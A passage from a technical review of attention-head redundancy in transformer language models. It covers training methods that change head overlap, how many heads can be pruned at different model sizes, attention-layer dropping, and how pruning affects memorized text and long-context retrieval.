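H is the number of heads in the layer, and cos is cosine similarity. V is a head's values, and O is its output before the output matrix. The position score multiplies two heads' attention weights A entry by entry and adds up the products, so it penalizes heads for attending to the same words.

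All three versions raised BLEU when Li, Tu and colleagues applied them to the encoder of a Chinese-English model, from 24.13 to 24.64 with the value score, 24.42 with the position score and 24.78 with the output score. Combining the scores brought no further gain. Applying the output score to all three kinds of attention raised BLEU from 27.64 to 28.51 for an English-German model and from 28.58 to 29.28 for a larger one.

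They did not test pruning, but they measured disagreement between heads and reported it as e^D, which has a maximum of 1. With the penalty, the score for head outputs rose from 0.881 to 0.997, which they interpret as making the outputs almost perpendicular. By their own formula, however, the outputs were already perpendicular on average before the penalty. D is the negative of the average similarity over all pairs of heads, including each head paired with itself, for which the similarity is always 1. With eight heads, these self-pairs add 8/64 = 0.125 to the average, and e^(−0.125) is 0.882, almost exactly the original score. A score of 0.997 means that the average similarity between different heads was about −0.14, so the penalty made the outputs point partly away from one another.

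This doesn't necessarily mean that the heads did more varied work. Suppose two heads are exact duplicates, with a cosine of 1. Reversing the signs of one head's value and output matrices changes the cosine to −1, but the head still adds the same vector to the residual stream. Training can therefore lower the penalty without making the heads any less redundant.

The position score is also hard to interpret because it adds up the overlap over every position in the sentence, and so falls as sentences get longer. Li, Tu and colleagues conclude from a score of 0.007 without a penalty that almost all heads attend to the same positions. But in a 40-token sentence, eight heads that always attended to eight different words would also score e^(−40/8), or 0.007.

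An, Lyu and colleagues (2020), in *Repulsive Attention*, pushed the heads' parameters apart directly, by changing the update that each head receives in training:

update of θᵢ ∝ (1/M) Σⱼ [−κ(θⱼ, θᵢ) · ∇U(θⱼ) + ∇κ(θⱼ, θᵢ)]

M is the number of heads, θᵢ stands for head i's parameters, U is the loss, and κ is large when two heads' parameters are close. The first term lowers the loss, with similar heads sharing their gradients, and the second pushes similar heads apart. On English-German translation, this method scored 28.4 BLEU, compared with 28.2 for a diversity penalty and 27.3 for the standard model. The 27.3 matches the score Vaswani and colleagues published, but Li, Tu and colleagues got about 27.6 when they trained the standard model themselves, so the comparison may overstate the gain by about 0.3.

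### Dropping heads at random

Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2020), in *Scheduled DropHead*, wanted to keep a few heads from dominating a layer. At each training step, their method drops every head with probability p and scales up the rest:

MHAtt(x) = (H / K) Σₕ mₕ · Attₕ(x)

Here mₕ is 0 if head h is dropped and 1 otherwise, and K is the number of heads kept. At test time, all heads are kept.

To see why this favors spreading a function over several heads, suppose a layer has four heads and must output 1. If one head supplies all of it, the output is 0 when that head is dropped and 4/3 when a different head is dropped. If each head supplies 0.25, dropping one leaves 0.75, which the scaling restores to 1, and the same holds for dropping two or three. Training lowers the average loss over all these cases, so it favors the even split.

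The pressure to duplicate a function weakens once a few heads perform it. Zhou and colleagues dropped heads at a rate of 0.2 for translation. At that rate, a function in one head is missing from 20% of training steps, a function in two heads from 4%, and a function in three from 0.8%. Each copy also takes up capacity that the model could have used for something else.

The DropHead schedule starts at the full rate, falls to zero early in training and then slowly rises again. Michel and colleagues found heads about equally important in the first two epochs, but Zhou and colleagues understood them to have shown that a few heads come to dominate at the very start, and chose a high initial rate for that reason. The results also give little support for a high rate only at the start. On English-German translation, the large model scored 28.7 BLEU both without DropHead and with a rate that only fell.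 It scored 29.0 with a rate that only rose, 29.2 with a constant rate and 29.4 with the full schedule.

Unlike most researchers working on such methods, Zhou and colleagues tested how well heads could be pruned. For each layer, they found the head whose removal did the most damage, then averaged that damage over the layers.

| Kind of attention | Change in BLEU, standard training | Change in BLEU, Scheduled DropHead |
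|---|---|---|
| Encoder self-attention | −0.47 | −0.28 |
| Cross-attention | −1.05 | −0.70 |
| Decoder self-attention | −0.32 | −0.25 |

When growing shares of heads were removed in order of the gradient score, models trained with DropHead kept more of their BLEU score than those trained without it, and the schedule helped further.

DropHead makes heads more prunable, but the test doesn't show that it does so by creating duplicates. Later layers may instead have learned to work with missing inputs, since DropHead zeroed a fifth of the heads at every training step and ordinary training zeroes none. Backup heads could also have formed, as in the hypothetical dropout example from *Causal scrubbing*. Resampling ablation would help here, because DropHead trains a model to handle missing head outputs but not outputs taken from other inputs.

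### Choosing heads for each input

Routing keeps all the heads but varies how much each contributes. Peng, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *A Mixture of h-1 Heads is Better than h Heads*, start by rewriting a layer of h heads as an average of h "experts", each of which leaves out one head. They then replace the equal weights 1/h with weights gᵢ(x) that a small network calculates from the input. Head j ends up with the multiplier

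h / (h − 1) · (1 − gⱼ(x))

With eight heads and equal weights of 1/8, every multiplier is 1, which gives ordinary attention. If the network puts all its weight on one expert, the head that this expert leaves out has a multiplier of 0 and the others have 8/7.

Training alternates between updating the small network while keeping the heads fixed and training the model with a single expert, drawn at random according to the current weights. Using a single expert amounts to dropping one head per layer. Peng and colleagues also trained models with only one of the two ingredients.

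| Training | English-German (BLEU) | German-English (BLEU) | Wikipedia text (perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.6 | 34.6 | 19.03 |
| Drop one head at random, no routing | 27.7 | 34.9 | 19.26 |
| Routing, no dropping | 27.5 | 34.8 | 19.12 |
| Routing and dropping | 28.4 | 35.5 | 18.71 |

Neither component had much effect alone. Random dropping helped most on German-English, which had only 160,000 training sentences. Peng and colleagues suggest that this is because small datasets benefit more from the protection dropping gives against overfitting.

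The routing spread weight fairly evenly across the eight experts. Peng and colleagues measured an entropy of 1.91 for the full method, compared with 2.08 for equal weights. An entropy of 1.91 is equivalent to dividing the weight equally among 6.8 experts. They also looked for the words that most strongly activated each expert. For one expert these were computing terms, but the others showed no clear pattern.

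Peng and colleagues used a single expert per layer at test time, which removes one head from each layer. When the routing network chose the expert, BLEU fell by only 0.3. The model trained with random dropping lost 0.8 BLEU when the expert was chosen at random, the same condition it had trained under, so that training didn't make any one head dispensable.

Later methods switch off more heads at a time. In Zhang, Shen and colleagues' *Mixture of Attention Heads* (2022), a router picks a few heads for each token from a larger pool, so a model can have more heads without more computation per token. *MoH* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) keeps the usual number of heads and uses between 50% and 90% of them for each token. Some heads are always on, and a router chooses among the rest. An extra loss term keeps the router from sending most tokens to the same few heads.

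Jin and colleagues trained a language model with 882 million parameters on 200 billion tokens. With 75% of its heads active, it averaged 48.5% on six tests, compared with 47.9% for a standard model. The gain came entirely from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and both models averaged 51.6% on the other five tests. The larger models in the study generally did worse on TruthfulQA than the smaller ones.

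They also converted Llama 3 8B and report a gain of 2.4 points over the original with 75% of the heads active. But before the conversion, they had trained the model on 300 billion more tokens with all its heads. On a slightly different set of tests, that intermediate model averaged 64.7%, and the converted model averaged 64.8% after another 100 billion tokens of training. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from the extra training rather than the routing. The score on GSM8K fell from 58.6% to 56.9% after the conversion.

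Jin and colleagues checked whether routing changed the overlap and found modest decreases. In their language models, the average similarity of attention patterns, calculated with the same measure that Bhojanapalli and colleagues used, fell from 0.48 to 0.43, and the cosine similarity of outputs fell from 0.26 to 0.20. The results don't show that a quarter of the heads could be deleted, because different tokens use different heads.

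### Gates that respond to the text

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, gave each head a gate that depends on the token it is updating:

gₕ(x) = sigmoid(wₕ · x)

The vector wₕ is learned. These gates can open for one token and close for the next, whereas the gates of Voita and colleagues settled at one value per head. A finer-grained version of the method uses a separate gate for each entry of the head's output.

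The main experiments used models with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for any token. Adding one gate per head lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.792 and raised MMLU from 58.8% to 60.1%, and it added only 1.6 million parameters. Increasing the number of heads from 32 to 48 per layer helped less, although it added 201 million parameters. Perplexity fell only to 5.953, and MMLU did not improve.

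The gates also reduced attention to the first token. Without them, it received 46.7% of all attention on average, but with one gate per head it received only 7.3%. A closed gate suppresses a head's output, which reduces the need for the head to attend to a token that carries no information. A search for idle heads based on first-token attention would therefore find few in such a model, even if many were idle.

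A larger output matrix can compensate for a small gate, so the average gate value of 0.17 does not mean that heads were mostly idle. Qiu and colleagues focus on how far the gates close, not on how similar the heads are or how many can be pruned.

The researchers attribute the improvement partly to sparsity (most gate values are close to zero) and partly to the gate's nonlinearity. Without the gate, a head's value and output matrices act as a single linear map, so a nonlinear step between them lets the head compute more. The finer gates lowered perplexity by 0.265. Restricting these gates to values between 0.5 and 1, so that they could never close, still lowered it by 0.126. Normalizing each head's output, without any gates, lowered it by 0.179. A large part of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on switching heads off.

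Gating affects how idle heads become during training. *Surgical Repair* revives heads that are already dormant, which would make them harder to prune if they learn something useful.

### Changed overlap or ordinary regularization

The table compares the main results. Only the pruning tests of Zhou and colleagues removed heads permanently.

| Method | Test | Standard | With the method | Similarity of heads | Removal of heads |
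|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output penalty (Li, Tu and colleagues) | English-German, BLEU | 27.64 | 28.51 | Lower, but by a flawed measure | Not tested |
| Scheduled DropHead (Zhou and colleagues) | English-German, larger model, BLEU | 28.7 | 29.4 | Not measured | Less harmful |
| Routing and dropping (Peng and colleagues) | English-German, BLEU | 27.6 | 28.4 | Not measured | Less harmful if the router chooses |
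| Routing (Jin and colleagues) | Six tests, % | 47.9 | 48.5 | Slightly lower | Only token by token |
| One gate per head (Qiu and colleagues) | Perplexity | 6.026 | 5.792 | Not measured | Not tested |

Diversity penalties and DropHead should have opposite effects on overlap, but they produced about the same gain on English-German translation with the larger model. Li, Tu and colleagues gained 0.70 BLEU by making heads differ more, and Zhou and colleagues gained 0.7 by making the model depend less on each head. Both methods could help if the penalty removes wasteful duplicates and DropHead adds useful backups. But the gains may also have little to do with overlap. Both methods are regularizers, meaning they make it harder for a model to fit accidental features of its training data, and almost any well-chosen regularizer can improve a translation model a little.

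An and colleagues' results on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, favor this second explanation. The researchers measured the average distance between the outputs of several attention heads in an older type of network.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Distance between heads |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.79 | 1.293 |
| Diversity penalty | 84.55 | 1.606 |
| Repulsion | 84.58 | 1.688 |
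| Repulsion with random noise | 84.76 | 1.370 |

The most accurate version barely increased the distance between heads. If separating the heads were the main cause of the gains, this version should have gained the least. The added noise may have acted as a regularizer.

But regularization in general doesn't explain all of the gains, because it matters what is dropped. Zhou and colleagues found that ordinary dropout on attention left BLEU at 28.7, while DropHead raised it. They also reduced dropout in the feed-forward blocks from 0.3 to 0.2 when they used DropHead, so the exact size of its effect is uncertain. Peng and colleagues gained only 0.1 BLEU from randomly dropping heads on the same language pair, though with a smaller model and a lower drop rate.

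The evidence that training can change how easily heads can be pruned is stronger than the evidence that changing their overlap improves model quality. A stronger test would be to train the same model with a diversity penalty, with DropHead and with ordinary dropout, tuning the total amount of regularization separately for each, then measure how well each head's output can be reconstructed from the other heads and remove heads singly and in groups. If the diversity penalty removes duplicates, removing a single head should do more damage than in the model trained with ordinary dropout. If DropHead creates duplicates, removing a single head should do less damage, but removing all the copies together should still disable the function they share.

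## Comparing prunability across model sizes

How many heads a model can lose depends on its training and perhaps on its size. Michel and colleagues removed about 40% of BERT's 144 heads before performance noticeably dropped. Bansal and colleagues removed about 70% of the 4,608 heads in OPT-66B, a model with around 600 times as many parameters. These figures suggest that larger models need a smaller share of their heads, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to establish this.

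### Why the percentages don't line up

Both studies ranked heads by the gradient score, but Michel and colleagues had fine-tuned BERT for a single task, while Bansal and colleagues prompted OPT-66B without further training. The studies also used different tests and tolerated different drops in performance. Other studies add learned gates and retraining, which can change the share of removable heads in the same model severalfold.

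How prunable a model appears depends on the choice of test, even when everything else stays fixed. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, an October 2026 preprint, one method removed 61% of the heads in GPT-2-XL when they were selected using Wikipedia text, but 47% when they were selected using LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. *ElastiFormer* (2024) reports that removing random heads from a small Gemma 2 model changed its predictions at different rates on mathematics and programming problems.

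Prunability also depends on what the model is used for. *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (2025) examines Mistral-7B and a version tuned to turn documents into vectors for search. It concludes that attention layers are more critical in such search models than in models that generate text, although both have the same architecture.

### OPT-66B

OPT-66B has 64 layers with 72 heads each. Bansal and colleagues removed these heads 10% at a time, in order of the gradient score. They repeated this for each of 14 tasks, including common-sense questions and reading comprehension, with zero, one or five solved examples in the prompt. Average accuracy changed little until about 70% of the heads were gone.

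The feed-forward blocks seemed much harder to remove. Without solved examples, average accuracy held until about 20% of the blocks were gone, and with examples it began to fall sharply after 10%. But removing a feed-forward block is more like removing all 72 heads in a layer than removing a single head, so the difference between 70% for heads and 20% for blocks partly reflects how finely the researchers could choose what to cut.

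They also removed both kinds of component together, using rankings averaged over all the tasks.

| Solved examples in the prompt | Heads removed | Feed-forward blocks removed | Drop in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 20% | 5 points |
| 1 | 70% | 10% | 6 points |
| 5 | 60% | 20% | 4 points |

The cuts in the first row remove around 24 billion parameters, over a third of the model.

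The average probably somewhat overstates how dispensable the heads are. On two tasks, WSC and CB, zero-shot accuracy rose after 70% of the heads were removed, and on a third, MultiRC, the intact model already scored poorly. When a model does little better than guessing, removing heads can't lower its score much, so such tasks help keep the average flat.

As described under importance scores, the rankings for different tasks shared most of their top heads, even where they otherwise agreed only weakly. The tasks also became more alike with more examples in the prompt. Pruning by ReCoRD's ranking did extra harm on COPA and Winogrande, but this faded with five examples.

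Bansal and colleagues then tested the average ranking on two datasets they hadn't used to compute it. On MathQA, a set of mathematics questions, accuracy stayed within one or two points of the result with the dataset's own ranking. The average ranking worked less well on LAMBADA. A common set of heads is therefore useful for many tasks, but it isn't enough for every kind of text.

The researchers also looked for induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. They used repeated sequences of random tokens to score every head separately on matching and copying. When they removed heads by average importance, the total matching score fell slowly at first and then steeply once 40% were gone. Average accuracy on the tasks held until about 70% were gone, so the model could apparently lose many heads with some matching ability before accuracy dropped.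 This is consistent with the tasks not needing those heads, though some of them may also have been duplicates.

Bansal and colleagues suggest that large language models may be undertrained for learning from examples in the prompt. They connect this to a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues, which found that developers were training large models on too little text for their size. On this view, more training, or training aimed at useful operations such as token matching, would make more of the heads important. The hypothesis is reasonable, but Bansal and colleagues studied only one fully trained model, so they couldn't test it.

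### Two Pythia models with equal numbers of heads

*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* gives the number of heads removed from three models, allowing a comparison within one study. The paper is mainly about memorized text, which the pruned models reproduced less often. Its method freezes the model's weights and fits on-off gates, penalizing open gates and any rise in loss.

| Model | Parameters | Heads | Removed, chosen on Wikipedia text | Removed, chosen on LAMBADA |
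|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 1.5 billion | 1,200 | 729 (61%) | 558 (47%) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 1,024 | 396 (39%) | 249 (24%) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 1,024 | 374 (37%) | 244 (24%) |

The larger Pythia model did not lose a larger share of its heads on either text, and the smallest of the three models lost the largest share. Size alone therefore doesn't determine the share. The choice of heads also mattered. Removing the chosen heads lowered Pythia-6.9B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 6.90 to 6.73, while removing the same number at random raised it to 17.20.

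These counts probably understate how many heads each model could lose without doing worse, since all three pruned models had lower perplexity than the originals on Wikipedia text. The method ran for 1,000 steps and kept the set of gates that gave the lowest loss relative to the intact model on a batch of eight texts, so the number of heads removed depends partly on which step happened to have a favourable batch. A difference of two percentage points between the Pythia models therefore means little, and even the gap to GPT-2-XL is uncertain. GPT-2-XL also differs from Pythia in its training text and in how it arranges attention and feed-forward blocks.

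*Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025) reports a different pattern when heads are removed at random. Average accuracy at learning from examples fell from 66% to 36% in Gemma-2B and from 75% to 48% in Llama-2-7B, but only from 75% to 73% in Llama-2-13B and from 81% to 78% in Llama-3-70B. The larger models may have lost less accuracy only because a given number of heads is a smaller share of a larger model, or because the random selections in the smaller models happened to include a critical head. Removing one such head can do severe damage, as the removals from the first layer of Qwen models showed. Ruling out these explanations would require many random selections, with equal shares of heads removed from each model.

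### Substitutes for a missing head

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, followed several model families over size, though they measured something other than the removable share. They removed one head, i, and rescaled another head in the same layer, j, by whatever factor best restored the model's predictions on that input:

S(i → j) = 1 − (remaining change in predictions with j rescaled) / (change in predictions without i)

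A score of 1 means that j can fully make up for the loss, and 0 means that it doesn't help. For each head, the researchers used the score of the best substitute in the layer. A layer with more heads offers more candidates, which raises the best score even if the heads are no more alike, so they also ran the comparison with only two candidates per head. The first four rows below are pretrained models, and the rest are small GPT-2-style models that the researchers trained on equal amounts of text.

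| Model | Recovered by the best head in the layer | Recovered by the better of two |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.3% | 16.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.0% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.1% | 21.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 44.3% | 27.5% |
| 12 layers × 9 heads | 18.8% | 11.4% |
| 12 layers × 12 heads | 21.3% | 12.4% |
| 12 layers × 18 heads | 25.2% | 13.3% |
| 9 layers × 12 heads | 24.1% | 12.6% |
| 18 layers × 12 heads | 21.5% | 13.3% |

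In Qwen2.5, substitutes improved with model size even when each head had only two candidates, so having more candidates doesn't fully explain the improvement. In the small models, the best substitute improved when Chen and colleagues widened the network but not when they deepened it. They take this to mean that depth adds more independent functions. However, the 12 × 18 and 18 × 12 models, which both have 216 heads, score the same with two candidates, so most of the advantage of width comes from having more heads to choose from in each layer. Chen and colleagues also searched for substitutes only within each head's own layer, while a deeper model would have more of them in other layers.

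A head with a good substitute is not necessarily prunable. Chen and colleagues used the intact model's predictions to find the best substitute and the best factor separately for each input, and a frozen model with a missing head has no such search. Also, two heads that can replace each other can't both be removed.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how well the remaining components compensate on their own and found the opposite trend. They tested six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on sentences like the one about Mary and John from the circuit experiments. They removed the heads that retrieve the correct name until the heads' direct contribution had fallen by 0.5 logits, then measured how much of that loss reached the output. The rest of the network made up for all of the loss in the smallest model, but in the largest,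 about 0.38 logits of it reached the output.

Much of the compensation in the small model came from heads that suppress copied names. These heads normally lowered the correct name's advantage by about 1.1 logits at 410 million parameters but by only 0.2 at 12 billion, so the large model had less suppression to release when the name disappeared. Other heads also responded less in the larger model. In a separate test on new sentences, with about 0.8 logits removed, they offset about 80% of the drop that remained after this release in the smallest model and 9% in the largest. Gupta and colleagues also report less repair in larger models when they masked half of the eligible heads. This is one narrow task, but the results count against the idea that larger models tolerate pruning because they have better backups.

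### Dropping whole attention layers

Researchers have more comparable results for removing all the attention in a layer. He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, scored each attention layer by how little it changes the residual stream:

score = 1 − cos(x, x + Attn(x))

Here x is the vector that enters the layer and Attn(x) is what attention adds to it. If the addition is perpendicular to x and a tenth as long, the cosine is 0.995 and the score is 0.005. They removed the lowest-scoring layers without retraining. The next table averages results from the four multiple-choice tests they ran on all of these models.

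| Model | Attention layers | Intact | About 40% removed | Half removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 65.0 | 63.4 | 62.9 |
| Llama-2-70B | 80 | 72.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 67.6 | 65.8 | 55.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 80 | 75.1 | 75.2 | 73.3 |

Removing 40% of the attention layers did not lower the scores of either 70-billion-parameter model, but it lowered the smaller models' scores by between one and two points. This is the clearest evidence that a larger model can do without a larger share of its attention. With half of the attention layers removed, Llama-3-8B's performance collapsed while Llama-3-70B lost 1.8 points, but the two Llama 2 models lost about as much as each other.

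Attention layers were also easier to remove than feed-forward blocks when He and colleagues removed equal numbers of each. Llama-2-13B's score across eight tests fell from 68.2% to 68.1% without eight attention layers, and to 61.9% without eight feed-forward blocks. This supports part of what Bansal and colleagues found in OPT-66B, where the units they compared differed in size. *Attention Is All You Need but You Don’t Need All of It* also reports that Llama-2-13B's performance dropped by only 0.9% without a third of its attention layers.

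The layers removed first were mostly deep ones, though usually not the last. In a later version of the work, *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) attribute the redundancy to three things: attention concentrates on few tokens, the vectors at different positions become too similar, and attention adds little compared with what is already in the residual stream. They also found redundancy in models with random weights, which suggests that a low score comes partly from the architecture. These models have no abilities to lose, so their redundancy can't mean that the attention layers are unnecessary for a task.

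Harder tests can reverse the result. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) skipped attention in the top layers of several models. Some of the models still did well on questions about capital cities, reading comprehension and news summaries, but all of them scored no better than chance on mathematics exercises. Performance on tasks that require written solutions also fell the most when Liu and Liu pruned the upper layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and the four tests in the table include no such tasks.

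### Recent models with grouped-query attention

In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values, which changes what counts as removing a head. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) removes a set together with all the query heads that use it. In Llama 3.1 8B, four query heads share each set, so keeping one needed head means keeping the other three. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, it would mean keeping fifteen others.

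If 70% of heads were removable and scattered at random, the chance that a whole group is removable would be 0.7⁴, or 24%, for groups of four, but 0.7¹⁶, or 0.3%, for groups of sixteen. A study that removes whole groups would find far less to prune in a model with groups of sixteen than in one with groups of four, even though the same share of individual heads is unnecessary in both. Real heads aren't scattered at random. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that in Qwen3-8B, heads in the same group do similar damage when removed one at a time.

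That experiment removed heads one at a time from layer 35, near the top of the model. Most removals had little or no effect on GSM8K, but a few lowered accuracy by around 60 percentage points. Upper layers can therefore contain both critical and dispensable heads. The result is consistent with the large drop on GSM8K that Sok and colleagues found when they pruned Qwen3-4B. Neither study establishes how the share of removable heads changes with size in these models.

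### Effects of training length

The available measurements don't show the removable share of heads falling as training continues, as it should if undertraining leaves heads unused. He et al. measured the importance of the attention layers in MAP-Neo-7B at intervals of 500 billion training tokens. The scores stayed low throughout and changed much more slowly than those of the feed-forward blocks. He et al. conclude that redundancy is an inherent property of attention, but for these checkpoints they report only the scores, not the effect of removing the layers.

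*Learning to Forget Attention* (2026) reports that redundancy in GPT-2 rose from 0.52 after 10,000 training steps to 0.72 after 300,000. It defines redundancy by how closely a linear function can predict a layer's attention output from the vectors entering the layer. A predictable output may still be necessary, as may a head that can be rebuilt from others. Even so, if undertraining caused the redundancy, this measure would be expected to fall with more training.

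The two 70-billion-parameter Llama models are more directly comparable. Meta trained Llama 3 on roughly seven times as much text as Llama 2, yet removing half of the attention layers lowered Llama-3-70B's score by 1.8 points, compared with 2.3 for Llama-2-70B on the same tests. The generations differ in other ways, including their training data, but much longer training didn't make all the attention layers necessary.

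The Pythia results support the same conclusion. The method removed about the same share of heads from the 2.8-billion-parameter model as from the 6.9-billion-parameter one, although the larger model should have had more unused heads because it had fewer training tokens per parameter. Every model in the family trained on the same number of tokens, so the larger model had about 40% as many per parameter as the smaller one.

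### Weighing the explanations

Having more heads could itself raise the removable share, because more heads can duplicate one another. Chen and colleagues tested this in three small models with the same number of parameters, dividing each layer into 6, 12 or 24 heads. The best substitute for a head recovered 20.1% of the damage with 6 heads and 25.8% with 24. But when each head had only two candidate substitutes, recovery was 14.1%, 12.4% and 13.7%, so the increase came from having more candidates, not from heads becoming more alike. A wider choice of substitutes could help a developer decide what to prune, but it only weakly explains a rise from 40% to 70%.

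Easier tests probably explain more of large models' apparent redundancy. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, changing the text shifted the share of removable heads by 13 to 15 percentage points in each of the three models, far more than the difference between the two Pythia models. A fixed test also becomes easier as models improve. If a model must give the right answer a score of at least 1 to choose it, a large model that starts at 3 can lose half its score to pruning and still answer correctly, while a small model that starts at 1.5 would fail after the same proportional loss. Measured by accuracy, the large model would then look more redundant even if both depended equally on their heads.

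Upper layers that add little could plausibly explain the results of removing whole attention layers, since deep layers tended to be removed first at every model size. This explains less of the result for OPT-66B. Its important heads were mostly in the middle layers, but its token-matching heads were in the upper half, and the test results alone don't show whether the removed heads were idle.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) assigned a known function to 18.8% of the heads in Pythia-160M and 16.9% in Pythia-410M, which suggests that the share of heads with a recognizable function may not change with model size. But it examined only the 30 highest-ranked of 144 heads in the smaller model and the 80 highest-ranked of 384 in the larger. This capped both shares at 20.8%, so their similarity is partly a result of the method.

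*Train Large, Then Compress* (2020) found that larger RoBERTa models could lose more of their individual weights than smaller ones. However, all the models were trained for the same amount of time, so the larger ones had taken fewer steps, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of training.

A better comparison would fix the allowed increase in loss and find how much can be removed from each model. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, similarly define compressibility as the largest amount of compression that raises the loss by no more than a chosen ε. They measured it in Pythia models of different sizes and at different points in training, mainly by storing the weights less precisely or splitting matrices into smaller factors. The same measurement could be made for heads, using one method to choose which to remove and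 keeping all other weights frozen.

Pythia's saved checkpoints would help to separate the effects of size and training. After about 41% of its training, Pythia-2.8B has seen as many tokens per parameter as Pythia-6.9B has at the end. If larger models can lose a larger share of their heads because they are undertrained, that share should be similar for these two models and smaller for the fully trained Pythia-2.8B. Testing the effect of the number of heads would require new models with equal parameters and training but different numbers of heads per layer. Each comparison should measure both the rise in loss on ordinary text and performance on matched problems, on which the intact models score equally. If the larger model's advantage disappears on the matched problems, the original tests were too easy for it. Measuring the size of each removed head's output would then show whether the heads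 that only the larger model can spare had little output or produced output that the tests didn't require.

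## Tests on rare inputs and capabilities outside the pruning benchmark

A pruning benchmark can miss what a head does because the inputs that need the head are rare or absent. Suppose a head matters on one input in 1,000, and removing it adds 2.0 to the loss there. On that input, the probability of the right token falls to about 14% of its original value. The average loss rises by only

2.0 × 1/1,000 = 0.002

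which would raise a perplexity of 10.00 to 10.02. The chance that a random test of 500 items contains no such input is

(1 − 1/1,000)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

If a type of input occurs about once in 1,000 items, a benchmark needs about 3,000 randomly sampled items for a 95% chance of including at least one. Even then, one extra wrong answer caused by pruning is hard to distinguish from the few answers that change after any slight alteration to a model.

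Small gains on other inputs can also hide the damage. If removing the head lowers the loss by 0.003 on each of the other 999 inputs, the average improves by about 0.001 and the head looks harmful. The damage becomes visible when many such heads are removed together. Removing 100 heads that each matter on a different 0.1% of inputs would affect 10% of inputs and raise the average loss by 0.2.

### Memorized text

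In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro tested word-for-word recall of training text, which pruning benchmarks leave out. They prompted a model with the first k tokens of a text and always took the most likely next token. They counted the text as memorized if the model reproduced the following k tokens exactly.

They chose which heads to remove with the frozen-weight gates described under model size, which minimize

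max(0, L_gated − L_intact) + 0.0001 · Σₕ σ(αₕ)

Here L is the loss on the selection text, αₕ is a learned number, σ is the sigmoid function, and head h is on if σ(αₕ) is above 0.5. The first term is zero whenever the pruned model does at least as well as the intact one, so the objective then only pushes gates to close. The table gives the results for GPT-2-XL.

| Version | Heads left | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Texts reproduced, k = 16 | k = 32 | k = 50 |
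|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1,200 | 10.08 | 5,590 | 5,540 | 4,800 |
| Pruned with gates | 471 | 9.16 | 315 | 473 | 1,103 |
| Pruned at random | 471 | 146.82 | 140 | 330 | 910 |

Without the 729 heads that the gates closed, the model predicted Wikipedia text better but reproduced 91.5% fewer memorized texts from 32-token prompts. The two Pythia models reproduced 2,875 and 3,500 texts, down from 20,000. The intact models depended on many of these heads to recite text, even though the heads looked redundant or slightly harmful on the selection benchmark. Removing them can help keep the model from reproducing private text, but it can also keep the model from quoting a statute when a user asks for it.

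The counts probably exaggerate how much the models forgot. The GPT-2-XL set contained only texts that the intact model could reproduce, so the count could only fall. One wrong token also makes a whole text count as forgotten. If errors were independent, a model that got 92.6% of tokens right would reproduce only about 8.5% of 32-token passages, which is the share that survived here. Longer prompts also recovered more texts in GPT-2-XL, about 23% with 50-token prompts compared with 6% with 16-token prompts, although the sets of texts differed. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro acknowledge that sampling or longer prompts might still extract the text.

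They report each pruned model's quality only on the benchmark used to select its heads, though on different passages. The lower perplexity may therefore mean that the gates adapted the model to Wikipedia's style. They also selected heads with LAMBADA, but don't report how the models pruned using Wikipedia did on LAMBADA, or how those pruned using LAMBADA did on Wikipedia.

One measurement included training passages that GPT-2-XL couldn't recite. Pruning lowered the average logit gap between the two most likely tokens from 2.02 to 1.76 on these passages, and from 7.68 to 3.86 on memorized ones. The top token's lead therefore shrank much more on memorized text, but it also shrank a little on the rest.

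Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro think that many heads focusing on the same position together push the model towards the memorized continuation, but they note that their evidence is correlational. Before pruning, heads in GPT-2-XL put more than 95% of their attention on one position 1.76 times as often in memorized text as in other text. After pruning, they did so 1.32 times as often. The remaining heads also spread their attention more widely after pruning, so the removed heads may have reproduced the memorized text themselves, or their removal may have disturbed the heads that did.

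Random pruning reduced recitation further in GPT-2-XL, but a model with a perplexity of 147 can hardly recite anything. The random baseline may also contain a copying error, because the same counts of 140, 330 and 910 appear for removing 729 random heads and for removing 558. Each count is an average over five random selections, so three exact matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

The Pythia results are better evidence because general damage to the model can't explain the whole reduction in memorization. With 32-token prompts, removing selected heads from Pythia-2.8B left fewer memorized texts than removing random ones (2,875 compared with 4,326), and perplexity was also lower (7.32 compared with 18.30). *Pruning as a Defense* (2025) also found that memorization fell as more of a model was pruned, but pruning the attention layers raised perplexity.

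### Finding a fact in a long text

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the heads that copy information from a long prompt. They hid a sentence, the "needle", in 1,000 to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked a question that only this sentence answers. They counted a head as copying a token if the model was producing that token and the head gave its largest attention weight to the same token in the needle. The head's retrieval score is

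score = needle tokens that the head copied / all tokens in the needle

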